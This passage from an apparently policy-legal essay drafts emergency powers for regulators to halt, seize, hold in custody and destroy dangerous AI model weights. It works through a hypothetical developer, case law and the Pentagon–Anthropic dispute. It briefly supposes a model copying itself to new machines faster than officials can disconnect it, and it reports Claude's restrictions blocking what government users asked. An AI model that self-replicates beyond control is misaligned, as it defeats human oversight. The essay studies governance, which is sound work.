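> (1) If specific facts show that someone has disobeyed or is about to disobey an order to pause training or withhold a model, the Authority may take custody of storage devices that hold the model, and of keys and passwords that give access to it. (2) The Authority needs a warrant from a judge, who must find that no milder measure would make that person obey. (3) It must not remove a device that others need to protect life or health. (4) Custody ends when the order ends, and after 14 days at the latest unless a court extends it. (5) The state compensates anyone who suffers a loss and did not contribute to the danger or the disobedience.

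Suppose that at 02:00 on day 47, the morning after Northlab received its two orders, someone uses a shared administrator account to start sending a checkpoint to an unknown address outside the hall. The hall's operator notices the traffic and stops it after 20 minutes. At one gigabit per second, about 150 gigabytes have left by then, or 15 per cent of a one-terabyte model.

This gives the regulator grounds it lacked on day 46, when Northlab had just received its orders and nobody had disobeyed them. Threatening a fine would probably not be enough, because the regulator does not know who is responsible and a second attempt would need only two and a quarter hours. At 03:00 it orders the operator to disconnect Northlab's machines from the outside, using the sealing power as amended to include disconnection. This is the mildest measure that works overnight. It causes little disruption, because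 Northlab's training has already stopped and the hospital has its own connection.

At 10:00 the regulator asks a judge for a warrant covering four storage racks and every administrator key. The judge asks why revoking the accounts would not be enough. The regulator answers that the administrators could restore the accounts, and that any one of them may have started the upload. This justifies taking custody of the disks and keys, but not removing 65 tonnes of servers. The judge therefore allows the regulator only to seal the racks that hold the chips while inspectors check the servers' own disks for remaining copies.

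The inspectors then make an inventory with an engineer from the hall and an employee of Northlab. They record the serial number of each machine and the fingerprint of each checkpoint, photograph the racks, and copy the memory and logs. They also ask how many people hold keys to the cages around the racks. The Commission's officials should have settled that question on the first evening in Munich. Northlab receives a copy of the inventory so it can later prove what the regulator took.

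The inspectors trace the cables and storage systems and find that one of the four storage racks also holds the hospital's backups. Removing its disks would protect the public a little better, but would leave the hospital without backups if its main system failed. They leave that rack running and have Northlab's files on it encrypted with a key that the court keeps. They shut down the other three racks one at a time, with a hospital technician on the phone, and are ready to restore power if an alarm goes off.

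They take custody of the disks from those three racks and seal the racks' doors and network sockets. If the inspectors can check 125 servers a day, the remaining 125 racks of chips take four days, and they can unseal each group as they finish it. At the assumed price, this delays about $600,000 worth of computing that other customers might have used. Keeping all 125 racks sealed for 14 days would cost $3.36 million and add very little safety.

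Northlab's engineers still need a copy of the model to remove the dangerous capability, as the halt order requires. The inspectors therefore leave 64 chips and one copy on an isolated network in the hall, where the engineers can work under supervision. Somebody is more likely to copy the weights this way than if the regulator kept every copy, but Northlab has to be able to comply with the order.

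The seals lapse on day 54 unless a court extends them. The inspectors plan to remove the last ones from the chip racks on day 51, and they sign a second record of each seal's condition when they remove it. The orders and custody of the disks and keys all end at 10:00 on day 60 unless a court extends them. To keep the disks longer, the regulator would have to explain why it still needs them. If it has identified the person behind the upload by then, and Northlab has removed that person's access, custody of the encryption keys alone may be enough.

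These measures do not secure the copy abroad. Taking the passwords temporarily locks Northlab's staff out of the foreign account, but the company that runs the servers could issue new ones to anyone who convinces it that they represent Northlab. The regulator can ask that company to freeze the account and the foreign authorities to seize the disks, but neither has to agree.

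## Destroying models, data and equipment

The regulator has custody of most of Northlab's disks, and a court keeps the key to the files that stayed in the hall. Erasing everything would take a few hours and spare the state from guarding it, but no judge could give the model back if Northlab won its case a month later. The company would also have lost its best evidence, because an expert needs the file itself to repeat the officials' test. The fingerprint in the inventory only shows which file they tested.

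Destruction needs a more explicit legal basis than any other measure, separate from the power to seize, as in the Chemical Weapons Act. The statute must specify who may order destruction and in what emergencies officials may act alone. It should also allow destruction only when no milder measure would work, require officials to preserve the evidence, and specify who pays for a mistake. American officials have been making companies delete models since 2019 under statutes that contain none of these provisions for models.

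### Models that American companies had to delete

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) calls this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the rule that wrongdoers must give up their gains. The four best-known orders all followed violations of privacy or consumer law.

| Company | Violation, according to the FTC | What the company had to delete | How the FTC checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | It told Facebook users that its app would not collect identifying data, then collected it | The data, and any algorithm that came from it even in part | A sworn statement naming everyone who had received the data |
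| Everalbum (2021) | It misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had left | Those photos, face data used without consent, and models developed from users' photos | A sworn statement and a compliance report |
| WW International (2022) | Its Kurbo weight-loss app collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data, and models developed from it | Sworn reports by the company |
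| Rite Aid (2023) | Its shops used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely criminals, without reasonable safeguards | Customers' photos and videos, and models derived from them | Sworn reports by the company, which also had to tell recipients of the images to delete them |

The FTC's deadlines were short. Its final order gave Cambridge Analytica ten days, and Everalbum had ninety, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that the agency promised to publish Everalbum's compliance report.

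The legal basis is weaker than this record suggests. The FTC relied on its general authority over unfair and deceptive practices and, for WW, on a children's privacy statute. Neither mentions models. Cambridge Analytica had already collapsed and did not contest its order, and the other three companies settled. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) found that no court had yet ruled on the remedy. He thinks the FTC's power to seek injunctions could support it, because a 2021 Supreme Court decision stopped the agency from using that power to recover money but did not restrict forward-looking orders. This reading is reasonable, but a company with a billion-dollar model would have a strong incentive to challenge it in court.

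The FTC continued to issue similar orders until January 2025, when it imposed deletion terms on the location data brokers Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. Since then the agency has pulled back. It set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company, and Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) took this to mean that the agency would want evidence of consumer harm before calling a practice unfair. In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the face recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Law360 reports that the settlement required no deletion, and quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem".

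Clarifai deleted the material, although the FTC had not accused it of anything. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) puts the number of photos at about three million. According to The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), the company certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, and told a member of Congress nine days later that it had also deleted the models. By then it had held the photos for twelve years, so the models had probably lost most of whatever commercial value they had.

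In all these cases the regulator relied on the company's sworn statement. Lying under oath is a crime, which deters a firm that wants to stay in business, but the regulator cannot use the statement to find a copy that an engineer took home.

### Deleting a model for what it can do

*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) distinguishes deleting a model because of how a company made it from deleting it because of the harm it does. The first rests on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing, while the second is closer to a product recall. The FTC objected to how Rite Aid's shops used face recognition, which suggests the second kind, but its order covered models derived from the images Rite Aid had collected, and these may not have included the system that misidentified customers.

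Foreign authorities have also treated unlawful use of data as grounds for destroying a model. In January 2025, as Lee recounts, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a model that predicted which customers would run short of money, because Alipay had built it with data about some 40 million people who had not properly consented. A month earlier, the European Data Protection Board had advised that national authorities may order a company to erase a model it developed by unlawfully processing personal data.

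The FTC cases are a poor guide to deleting models with dangerous capabilities. A stray copy on a former employee's laptop hardly matters if the aim is to stop Everalbum from profiting, since the company cannot openly sell a product built on a model it swore it had deleted. But that copy would be enough to defeat an order meant to stop people from building a weapon.

Wilf-Townsend calls the standard wording of the FTC's orders a "no bad bytes" rule, because a company must delete a model if any of its training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed. He would have courts consider the company's culpability, the hardship to each side and to third parties, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough. For a dangerous model, the last of these should matter most. Culpability should have little bearing on whether to destroy the model, since an honest developer's weights can kill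 as many people as a dishonest one's, but it is relevant to who bears the loss.

LawAI suggests stretching the FTC's existing authority over unfair practices. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. If courts accepted that releasing a frontier model without proper safety work is unfair in this sense, the agency could seek deletion in a settlement. LawAI regards this as a stopgap at best. The present FTC seems unlikely to try it after the Rytr decision, and a settlement would also need Northlab's agreement.

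American law on biological weapons offers a better pattern. LawAI discusses using that law's injunction provision against the release of a model, which would be a new use. Section 176 of the federal criminal code, the neighbouring provision, is more useful on destruction. It lets the government seize a biological agent under a warrant if the type or quantity has no apparent peaceful justification, and destroy it after a hearing at which the government must prove its case. In "exigent circumstances", officials with probable cause may seize and destroy the agent without a warrant. The section covers agents, toxins and delivery systems, not model weights, but a legislature could copy its separate procedures for ordinary and emergency cases almost unchanged.

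### Destroying a product under EU law

In the European Union, destruction is an ordinary remedy for unsafe goods. Article 16 of the Market Surveillance Regulation (2019/1020) applies when a product endangers its users' health or safety or breaks the EU rules that govern it. The national authority must then require the company to take proportionate corrective action by a set date. The options range from a warning label to "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable".

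Article 16 leaves the destruction of a product to the company. If the company refuses, the authority can have the product withdrawn or recalled, or keep it off the market. Border authorities, however, have an express power to destroy dangerous imports themselves. A drafter who borrows from Article 16 and wants officials to be able to erase a model would therefore have to add that power.

The AI Act extends the Regulation to AI systems and treats each system as a product. Software can be rendered inoperable by, for example, cancelling its licence keys or sending out an update that disables it. Destroying it is harder to define, because a file of model weights is both the product and the means of making more copies. Read narrowly, Article 16 of the Regulation covers only the copies that customers have. Read broadly, it also covers the developer's master file. Proportionality favours the narrow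 reading in most cases, because a master file on a locked server endangers no user. A statute on AI should state which copies an order covers.

Article 16 would probably not help against Northlab on either reading, because the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Those rules give providers the Regulation's right to be heard but do not apply its list of corrective actions, and the strongest measures under Article 93 are withdrawal and recall.

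### Rotten poultry and healthy cedars

The American precedents on destruction without a hearing are old and concern property worth less than a frontier model. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors told a warehouse company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they considered putrid. An ordinance let them seize and destroy such food without hearing the owner. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance because the owner could sue afterwards and recover the poultry's value if it had been wholesome. The inspectors' opinion would not bind the judge in that lawsuit.

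The company had argued that there was no emergency because the poultry would keep for another three months in cold storage. The Court thought that was for the legislature to judge. The argument is much stronger for weights on an encrypted disk, which keep for years and which nobody will use by accident. Damages are also a poorer substitute for a model that no longer exists, since Northlab cannot buy another copy the way a company can buy more poultry at the market price. *Cold Storage* supports erasing a model that is spreading, but gives weak support for erasing one that officials have already secured.

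In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Virginia could order landowners to cut down their red cedars without compensating them for the loss in value of their land. The cedars carried a fungus that did them little harm but ruined apple trees nearby, and state law let the authorities order the felling of cedars close to orchards. The owners could keep the timber and received $100 towards the cost of felling. The Court reasoned that a state forced to choose between two kinds of property could sacrifice the one that mattered less to the public. The cedars' owners had done nothing wrong, which makes their case close to Northlab's.

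An American government may sometimes have to pay for property it destroys, even when the destruction is necessary. Police in McKinney, Texas, wrecked an uninvolved woman's house while pursuing a fugitive, and in 2023 a federal appeals court denied her compensation under the Constitution because the damage had been necessary. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that whether the Constitution requires compensation in such cases was an important question that the Court had not settled.

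European property law reaches similar results but puts more emphasis on a prior decision. In *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), English courts had convicted the publisher of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a manual for schoolchildren with a section on sex, and ordered that the copies seized by police be destroyed. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the right to property. It relied on a principle, common to European states, that allows the state to confiscate and destroy things after a lawful ruling that their use is illicit and dangerous to the public. An AI regulator could use this principle, but it would need such a ruling first.

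European law does not always require compensation either. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), the Court of Justice held that making Scottish fish farms destroy their stock after disease outbreaks, without compensation, did not breach the right to property, partly because disease is a normal business risk for fish farmers and the owners could keep using their farms. A frontier developer takes a comparable risk when it trains a model whose abilities nobody can predict.

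A legislature can pay more compensation than these courts require, and doing so would encourage developers to cooperate. Regulators depend on developers to report dangers and reveal where the copies are, and a company that expects to lose everything has little reason to do either. But paying full market value for a model that could help to kill people would protect reckless developers from the financial consequences of their actions. A reasonable compromise is to pay the cost of retraining the model if the finding of danger turns out to be wrong, and nothing for the model if it was right. Northlab's run had used about 4.36 million chip-hours when the halt took effect on day 46, so if the finding was wrong, the state would owe $10.9 million at the assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour. Owners of disks and other data who had no part in the danger should receive full compensation whether or not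 the finding was right.

### Keeping the weights in official custody

Holding a model in custody achieves most of what destroying it would, but allows a mistake to be reversed. A court can keep an encrypted copy on a disk with no network connection and divide the key among three offices, so that any two can decrypt it together but none can alone. This preserves the evidence and allows the model to be returned after a successful appeal. Researchers can also study, under supervision, how the dangerous capability arose and perhaps learn to remove it from other models. The AI Kill Switch Act would similarly require a developer to preserve the weights after a shutdown.

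The history of smallpox shows how hard it can be to secure and destroy dangerous material. After the disease died out, governments gathered the known stocks of the virus in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Health ministers have repeatedly put off destroying them, mainly because scientists wanted live virus to develop drugs and vaccines. In 1978 an infection linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England, had already killed a medical photographer who worked in the same building. The collection also missed some vials from the 1950s, which staff found in 2014 while clearing a storeroom on a US government campus in Maryland.

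A government that keeps a dangerous model may also be tempted to use it. A security agency might want a model that is excellent at writing code for cyberattacks, and officials with access to it could persuade themselves that the need is urgent. The statute should forbid any use except for testing, safety research and the developer's appeal, and a court should keep a record of each time anyone accesses the model.

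How long custody remains the better choice depends on how bad a leak would be. Suppose a copy in official custody has a one in a thousand chance of leaking each year, and a leaked copy has a one in ten chance of causing a hundred deaths. Each year of custody then causes 0.01 expected deaths, which equals $130,000 at the $13 million per life used earlier to price a mistaken halt. If there is a 5 per cent chance that an appeal court will find the model harmless, erasing it now has an expected cost of $545,000, counting only retraining. On these invented figures, custody costs less than erasure for about four years, which is long enough for most appeals. If a leak could kill a million people, one year of custody would cost $1.3 billion on the same scale, and the case for destruction would be overwhelming.

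That conclusion holds only if destruction removes the last copy. If another copy sits on a foreign server, erasing the guarded one barely lowers the risk and deprives defenders of material they need to study. The seizure in *Handyside* had the same weakness. The police took about 1,200 copies of the schoolbook from a print run of 20,000, and the publisher sold most of the rest. A regulator that asks a court to destroy a model should therefore have to say which other copies it knows of and how it has looked for more.

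### Erasing files and wrecking machines

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is, and the data stay on the disk until something overwrites them. Even overwriting can miss data on solid-state drives, which have spare storage that ordinary commands do not reach. Officials can use the drive's built-in command to wipe everything, or shred the drive. If a model's weights have only ever been on the disk in encrypted form, destroying every copy of the key is enough. This is the only safe method when the same disks also hold a hospital's records.

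Destroying the chips would rarely make sense. At 2025 prices of roughly $31,000 for a top-end chip, Northlab's 4,000 chips would cost about $125 million, nearly nine times the price of the training run. Destroying them would not erase any copy of the model, and the developer could rent others. If officials fear that someone will use the chips for another dangerous run, they can keep them sealed or seize them. Destroying a drive makes more sense when nobody can reliably wipe it, because it costs a few hundred dollars and its owner can replace it within days.

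### A power to destroy

The statute can treat spare copies and the last copy differently, because erasing a spare takes almost nothing from the developer:

> (1) If a credible risk exists, a court may order copies of a model erased once an identical copy is in safe custody. (2) A court may order the last known copy destroyed only if it finds that the model creates a danger of death or serious injury to many people, that the developer has had a fair chance to remove the danger, and that no form of custody would adequately protect the public. (3) Before carrying out an order under paragraph 2, the Authority must preserve the test results and logs, let an expert chosen by the developer repeat the tests, and wait until the time for appeal has passed. (4) If a model is spreading beyond its developer's control and no milder step would stop it in time, the Authority may erase running copies at once.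 It must keep one copy offline unless saving it would prolong the spread, and must report to a court within 24 hours. (5) If a court later finds that the conditions for destruction did not exist, the state pays the developer the cost of retraining the model. It fully compensates anyone else who loses equipment or data and did not contribute to the danger.

Paragraph 2 has stricter requirements than a halt order. A credible risk is enough to pause a run for 14 days, but a judge must find that the danger exists before anyone destroys the last copy. The developer's expert repeats the tests first, because nobody can repeat them once that copy is destroyed.

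Paragraph 4 covers the defined emergency, such as a model that copies itself to new machines faster than officials can disconnect them. Officials would seldom need to erase the last copy under this paragraph, since a file on an unplugged disk cannot spread. Erasing running copies may damage other people's computers, and paragraph 5 entitles the owners to compensation.

### What happens to Northlab's model

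Suppose that by day 58 Northlab's engineers have removed the weapon capability twice, and each time the testers have restored it with a few hours of further training. The regulator asks the court to extend its custody and order every copy of the model destroyed. It points out that somebody at Northlab tried to smuggle the model out, and inspectors still do not know who.

The court should extend custody and refuse to destroy the last known copy. The attempted upload is a good reason to keep the weights away from Northlab's staff, but they do not hold the key to the file, so they already cannot access them. Northlab has had only 12 days to repair the model, which is hardly fair, and its own expert has not yet repeated the tests. The regulator also cannot say that the copy in custody is the only one left.

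The court keeps one encrypted copy of each checkpoint, with a backup in a second building, and orders the spare copies in the hall erased. The engineers may keep using the copy on their 64 isolated chips for three months, after which the inspectors will erase it too unless the repair has succeeded. The inspectors destroy the key to the files stored beside the hospital's backups and leave the disks alone. They wipe the drives in custody and return them.

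The court orders Northlab to delete the copy abroad, which is the most important one to destroy because no official can guard it. An employee logs in with the passwords the regulator has been holding, while an inspector checks the copy's fingerprint and watches the deletion. Northlab then asks the foreign hosting company to confirm in writing that it has also deleted its backups. The regulator cannot check whether the company has missed any.

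An order also cannot recall the 150 gigabytes that left the hall on day 47. That fragment is too small to run the model, but it would become more useful if the recipient obtained the rest. The regulator therefore keeps the fragment's fingerprint on file and asks the large hosting platforms to watch for it.

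## Who decides, and how an order is challenged

The powers drafted for Northlab's country leave most first decisions to "the Authority" but do not identify it. A judge had to approve the inspection and the seizure in advance, but the regulator halted the training, banned the release and cut the network connection on its own. Who decides matters most for orders made without a judge's approval, because a company cannot get back the days it loses before a court hears its challenge.

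### Ministers, agencies and judges

A minister can act within hours, can call on the police and the intelligence services, and answers to parliament for mistakes. But a minister who wants to buy a model for the army might be reluctant to halt it, or might threaten a halt to get better contract terms. An independent agency is less likely to do either, provided the government cannot easily dismiss its head. American drafters cannot be sure of that protection, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of independent agencies while they were still challenging their dismissals.

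Judges are the most independent of the three, but they act only when someone brings a case and rarely have technical staff. They are best placed to control long-lasting or irreversible measures.

A statute can also require several signatures on an order. Suppose each official wrongly refuses one justified order in ten and wrongly approves one unjustified order in five. With one signature, 90 per cent of justified orders and 20 per cent of unjustified ones go out. If the officials decide independently, requiring two signatures reduces these figures to 81 and 4 per cent, which looks like a fair compromise, and requiring three reduces them to 73 and 0.8 per cent. In practice, officials read the same briefing and make the same mistakes, so extra signatures help less than these figures suggest.

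Under the text of the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but may sign an order even if both object. The President can dismiss all three, so requiring the other two to consent would do more to prevent careless orders than politically pressured ones. Requiring a second signature from the agency's chief scientist, who would have to vouch for the test results, would add more protection.

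### A hearing before the order or after it

American courts decide whether the government must hold a hearing before it acts with the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reading a questionnaire he had filled in and reports from his doctors. He could object in writing, but could get a full hearing only after the benefits stopped. The Supreme Court found this sufficient. It weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. Eldridge stood to lose a good deal, because a final decision could take more than a year. But the Court thought that medical reports were fairly reliable and that giving everyone a prior hearing would be expensive.

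The test leads to different results for the two orders that Northlab received on day 46. Holding a hearing after the release ban is easy to defend, because the ban cost the company almost nothing before day 60 and a warning might have prompted someone to upload the weights. The halt, however, cost $240,000 a day. The inspectors had tested only one checkpoint, and Northlab's engineers might have spotted an error in the set-up. Another day of training would have added little danger once the release ban was in force, so the regulator could have served the ban first and heard Northlab before ordering the halt.

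Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an effective remedy to anyone with an arguable claim that the state has violated a Convention right, though the body providing it need not be a court. Article 47 of the EU Charter guarantees a tribunal. Neither article requires a hearing before every emergency measure. In *France v People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran* (2011), the Court of Justice accepted that the EU may first freeze a group's assets without warning, because a warning would let the group move its money. But before deciding to keep the freeze, the EU must disclose its new evidence and hear the group. The same sequence would suit a ban on releasing a model, because model weights can be moved as quickly as money.

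A remedy also has to work in practice. A court that takes six months to rule on a 14-day halt cannot restore the time the developer lost.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

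The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services as essential to national security. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, an order the government later conceded had no statutory basis.

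Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that it was litigating in two courts because the Pentagon had issued separate designations under two statutes. One statute, section 3252 of title 10, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The other, section 4713 of title 41, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, not open disputes over contract terms. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo. Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it one business day after Hegseth's announcement. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. But the company cannot access or alter a model once the Pentagon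 has installed it, and the government stopped relying on the claim.

Lin applied the *Mathews* test and found that Anthropic could readily have corrected this misunderstanding if officials had asked. They had shown no urgency that justified acting before asking. Hegseth had declared that no milder measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of one. The Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude. Two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

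A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute about Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether it would perform as needed. Section 4713 lets an agency head delay notice when national security is urgently at stake. The majority found the process fair because the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it respond. It rejected the free-speech claim because it concluded that the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its campaign for AI regulation.

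The difference between "adversary" and "any person" explains part of the disagreement, but section 4713 also requires a risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. To apply this to a supplier that states its conditions openly, a court would have to rely mainly on "otherwise manipulate." The Supreme Court's reading of "other measures" in the eviction case suggests that this phrase should cover only acts similar to those listed before it. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* gives the best reply, that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to use an emergency power instead of the ordinary procurement channels that the administrative law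 blog Notice & Comment says the Pentagon bypassed.

The facts also looked different in the two courts. One refusal the government cited in California came from a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. Lin found that the limits on warfare and surveillance for the version built for national security users existed only in the contract.

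On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on 20 November, so the second designation remained in force. Lin decided to set aside the first designation. The government had already appealed against her March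 preliminary injunction.

Both rulings concern whom the government buys from, where it has wide freedom, so they don't settle how courts would treat a halt order, which stops a company's own work. But any government with a halt power could use it the way Hegseth used the threat of a designation. A statute should therefore bar the regulator from acting because of a developer's public statements or its refusal of a contract, and exclude anyone negotiating with the developer from the decision.

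### Whether a challenge suspends the order

In Germany, a legal challenge normally suspends an administrative order until the court rules. The authority can enforce the order immediately if it explains in writing why the public interest requires this, but a judge can then restore the suspension. In the EU's own courts, a contested decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it. The EU rule suits AI emergencies better, because under Germany's default rule a lab could challenge an order and publish its model's weights before the court rules.

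If a challenge does not suspend the order, the court needs to rule quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the second designation on 11 March and that the court refused on 8 April. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing military supplies during a war. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes that the California court had already blocked the first designation, so an injunction protected Anthropic under one statute while it was a banned supplier under the other. The refusal took four weeks, and although the court had expedited the case, the final ruling came 200 days after Anthropic filed it.

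A successful challenge may not end the order. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have consulted Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before listing it as a Chinese military company. Lin notes that the court still left the listing in place and sent the matter back to the Pentagon. An AI statute should specify what happens when a court finds a halt order unlawful. For instance, it could let the court keep the order in force for three days while the regulator corrects a purely procedural mistake.

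### The timetable in the AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917 sends challenges to the same appeals court. Suppose the Secretary orders a shutdown at noon on 1 March. The order takes effect without a hearing. The company has until noon on 3 March to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking does not suspend the order. If the Secretary does not answer within the next five days, by 8 March, the bill treats the request as refused. The company can petition the court until 30 April, and the bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer.

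The first deadline, 48 hours, is too short because a company that has just lost control of a model will spend that time dealing with the model. The presumed refusal is worse, because it lets the Secretary reject an argument without reading it and gives the judges no reasons to review. The bill requires a report to Congress about each order, but not a statement of reasons to the company. It also sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order.

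The Secretary must give the company notice and a chance for a hearing before fining it up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The bill does not guarantee a hearing before the shutdown, which may cost the company more than the fine. The table compares 30 days of compliance with 30 days of defiance for two hypothetical companies, one earning $3 billion a year from its model and the other $12 billion.

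| | $3 billion a year | $12 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost by complying | $247 million | $986 million |
| Net loss from complying, if the shutdown saves running costs worth half of revenue | $123 million | $493 million |
| Maximum fines for defying the order | $600 million | $600 million |

The smaller company would lose more by defying the order than by complying. For the larger one, it depends on how much switching off would save. Defying the order is $386 million cheaper if the company has leased its chips for years and saves nothing, but complying is $107 million cheaper if it saves the equivalent of half its revenue. The Secretary must also consider the company's good faith when setting the fine, so the fine might be well below the maximum. A fine of up to twice the model's daily revenue would deter both companies, provided the statute kept the maximum at no less than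 $20 million for developers that earn little.

The lack of an expiry date would do the most harm if the order were a mistake. If the larger company obeyed and the court again took 200 days, the company would lose $6.6 billion in revenue, and the bill provides no compensation.

General American law would probably not fill that gap. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government over officials' negligence, but exempts decisions that involve policy judgment, as a shutdown order nearly always would. In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, public order authorities must compensate people for losses from an unlawful measure even if no official was at fault. An AI statute could follow that rule but limit payment to losses such as the cost of idle chips, because a regulator facing a $6.6 billion claim might never act. Officials should pay personally only if they acted in bad faith.

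### Acting too soon and acting too late

Even limited compensation for wrongful halts makes a regulator more likely to wait, because the state usually pays nothing when the regulator wrongly fails to halt research. Perez treats both errors as failures of a stopping system.

People who fear state power can cite February 2026, when one official threatened both to blacklist a company as dangerous and to conscript it as essential. Others worry more about delay, and they have support inside the industry. Perez reports that more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories called in July for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside the companies, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Such evaluators could ease both fears, because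 a regulator that heard from them daily would have less excuse to wait and would find it harder to invent a danger they had not seen.

The two fears concern different stages of an order, so they conflict less than they seem to. Speed matters most in the first hours, before a model leaves the developer's control. The longer a company stays closed, the more an official can use the order to punish a critic. A statute can therefore let one official act alone for a day, then require more signatures, better evidence and a judge as time passes. It also needs the residual clause's ban on repeating a measure on the same facts.

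Few statutes require officials to explain a decision not to act, yet a government that hopes to use a model may have strong reasons to overlook its dangers. If the law required officials to decide within a few days of receiving serious evidence and to record their reasons, parliament could at least find out later who chose to wait.

### California's proposed commission

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), a proposed ballot measure, would give emergency powers to a seven-member commission. The governor would appoint three members, the attorney general two, and the leadership of each legislative chamber one. Members would serve six-year terms and could be removed only for cause.

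| | H.R. 9917 | California measure |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One cabinet secretary | A commission of seven |
| Trigger | An incident has occurred | Substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophe, imminent loss of human control, or active circumvention of required safety controls |
| Expiry | None | 14 days; an extension of up to 60 days needs an evidentiary hearing and written findings |
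| First court hearing | No deadline | Within 72 hours, if the company asks |
| If the authority stays silent | The company's petition fails | The order lapses |
| Maximum fine for defiance | $20 million a day | 20 per cent of Californian revenue during the violation |

Oldham's procedure is much better than the bill's. The commission could act before anyone was hurt, and would have to defend its evidence in public within two weeks. But the text does not specify whether one commissioner could issue an order at night without the other six. It also lists "bias favoring regulated entities" as a ground for removal but not bias against them, which would trouble anyone worried about a vindictive regulator.

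The fine is a surprisingly weak deterrent. If the company with $12 billion in annual revenue earns 15 per cent of it in California, it takes in $148 million there in a month, while the maximum fine for defying an order all month is about $30 million. Prison would deter its managers more. Under the measure, anyone who wilfully expands a system's capabilities in breach of an emergency order, and thereby creates a substantial risk of catastrophe, faces two to six years in prison.

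### A procedure for Northlab's regulator

The best parts of these models fit into one provision:

> (1) The head of the Authority and its chief scientist must both sign any order to halt, seal or withhold. If waiting for both would let the danger escape, a designated duty officer may sign alone, for 24 hours. (2) The order must give its reasons and explain why milder measures would fail. (3) The Authority must hear the developer before issuing the order if that is safe, and otherwise within 72 hours. (4) A challenge does not suspend the order, but a court must decide within seven days whether to suspend it. (5) The Authority may not act because of a developer's public statements or refusal of a contract, and nobody negotiating with the developer may take part in the decision. (6) Within five days of receiving evidence of a credible risk, the Authority must decide whether to act and record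 its reasons.

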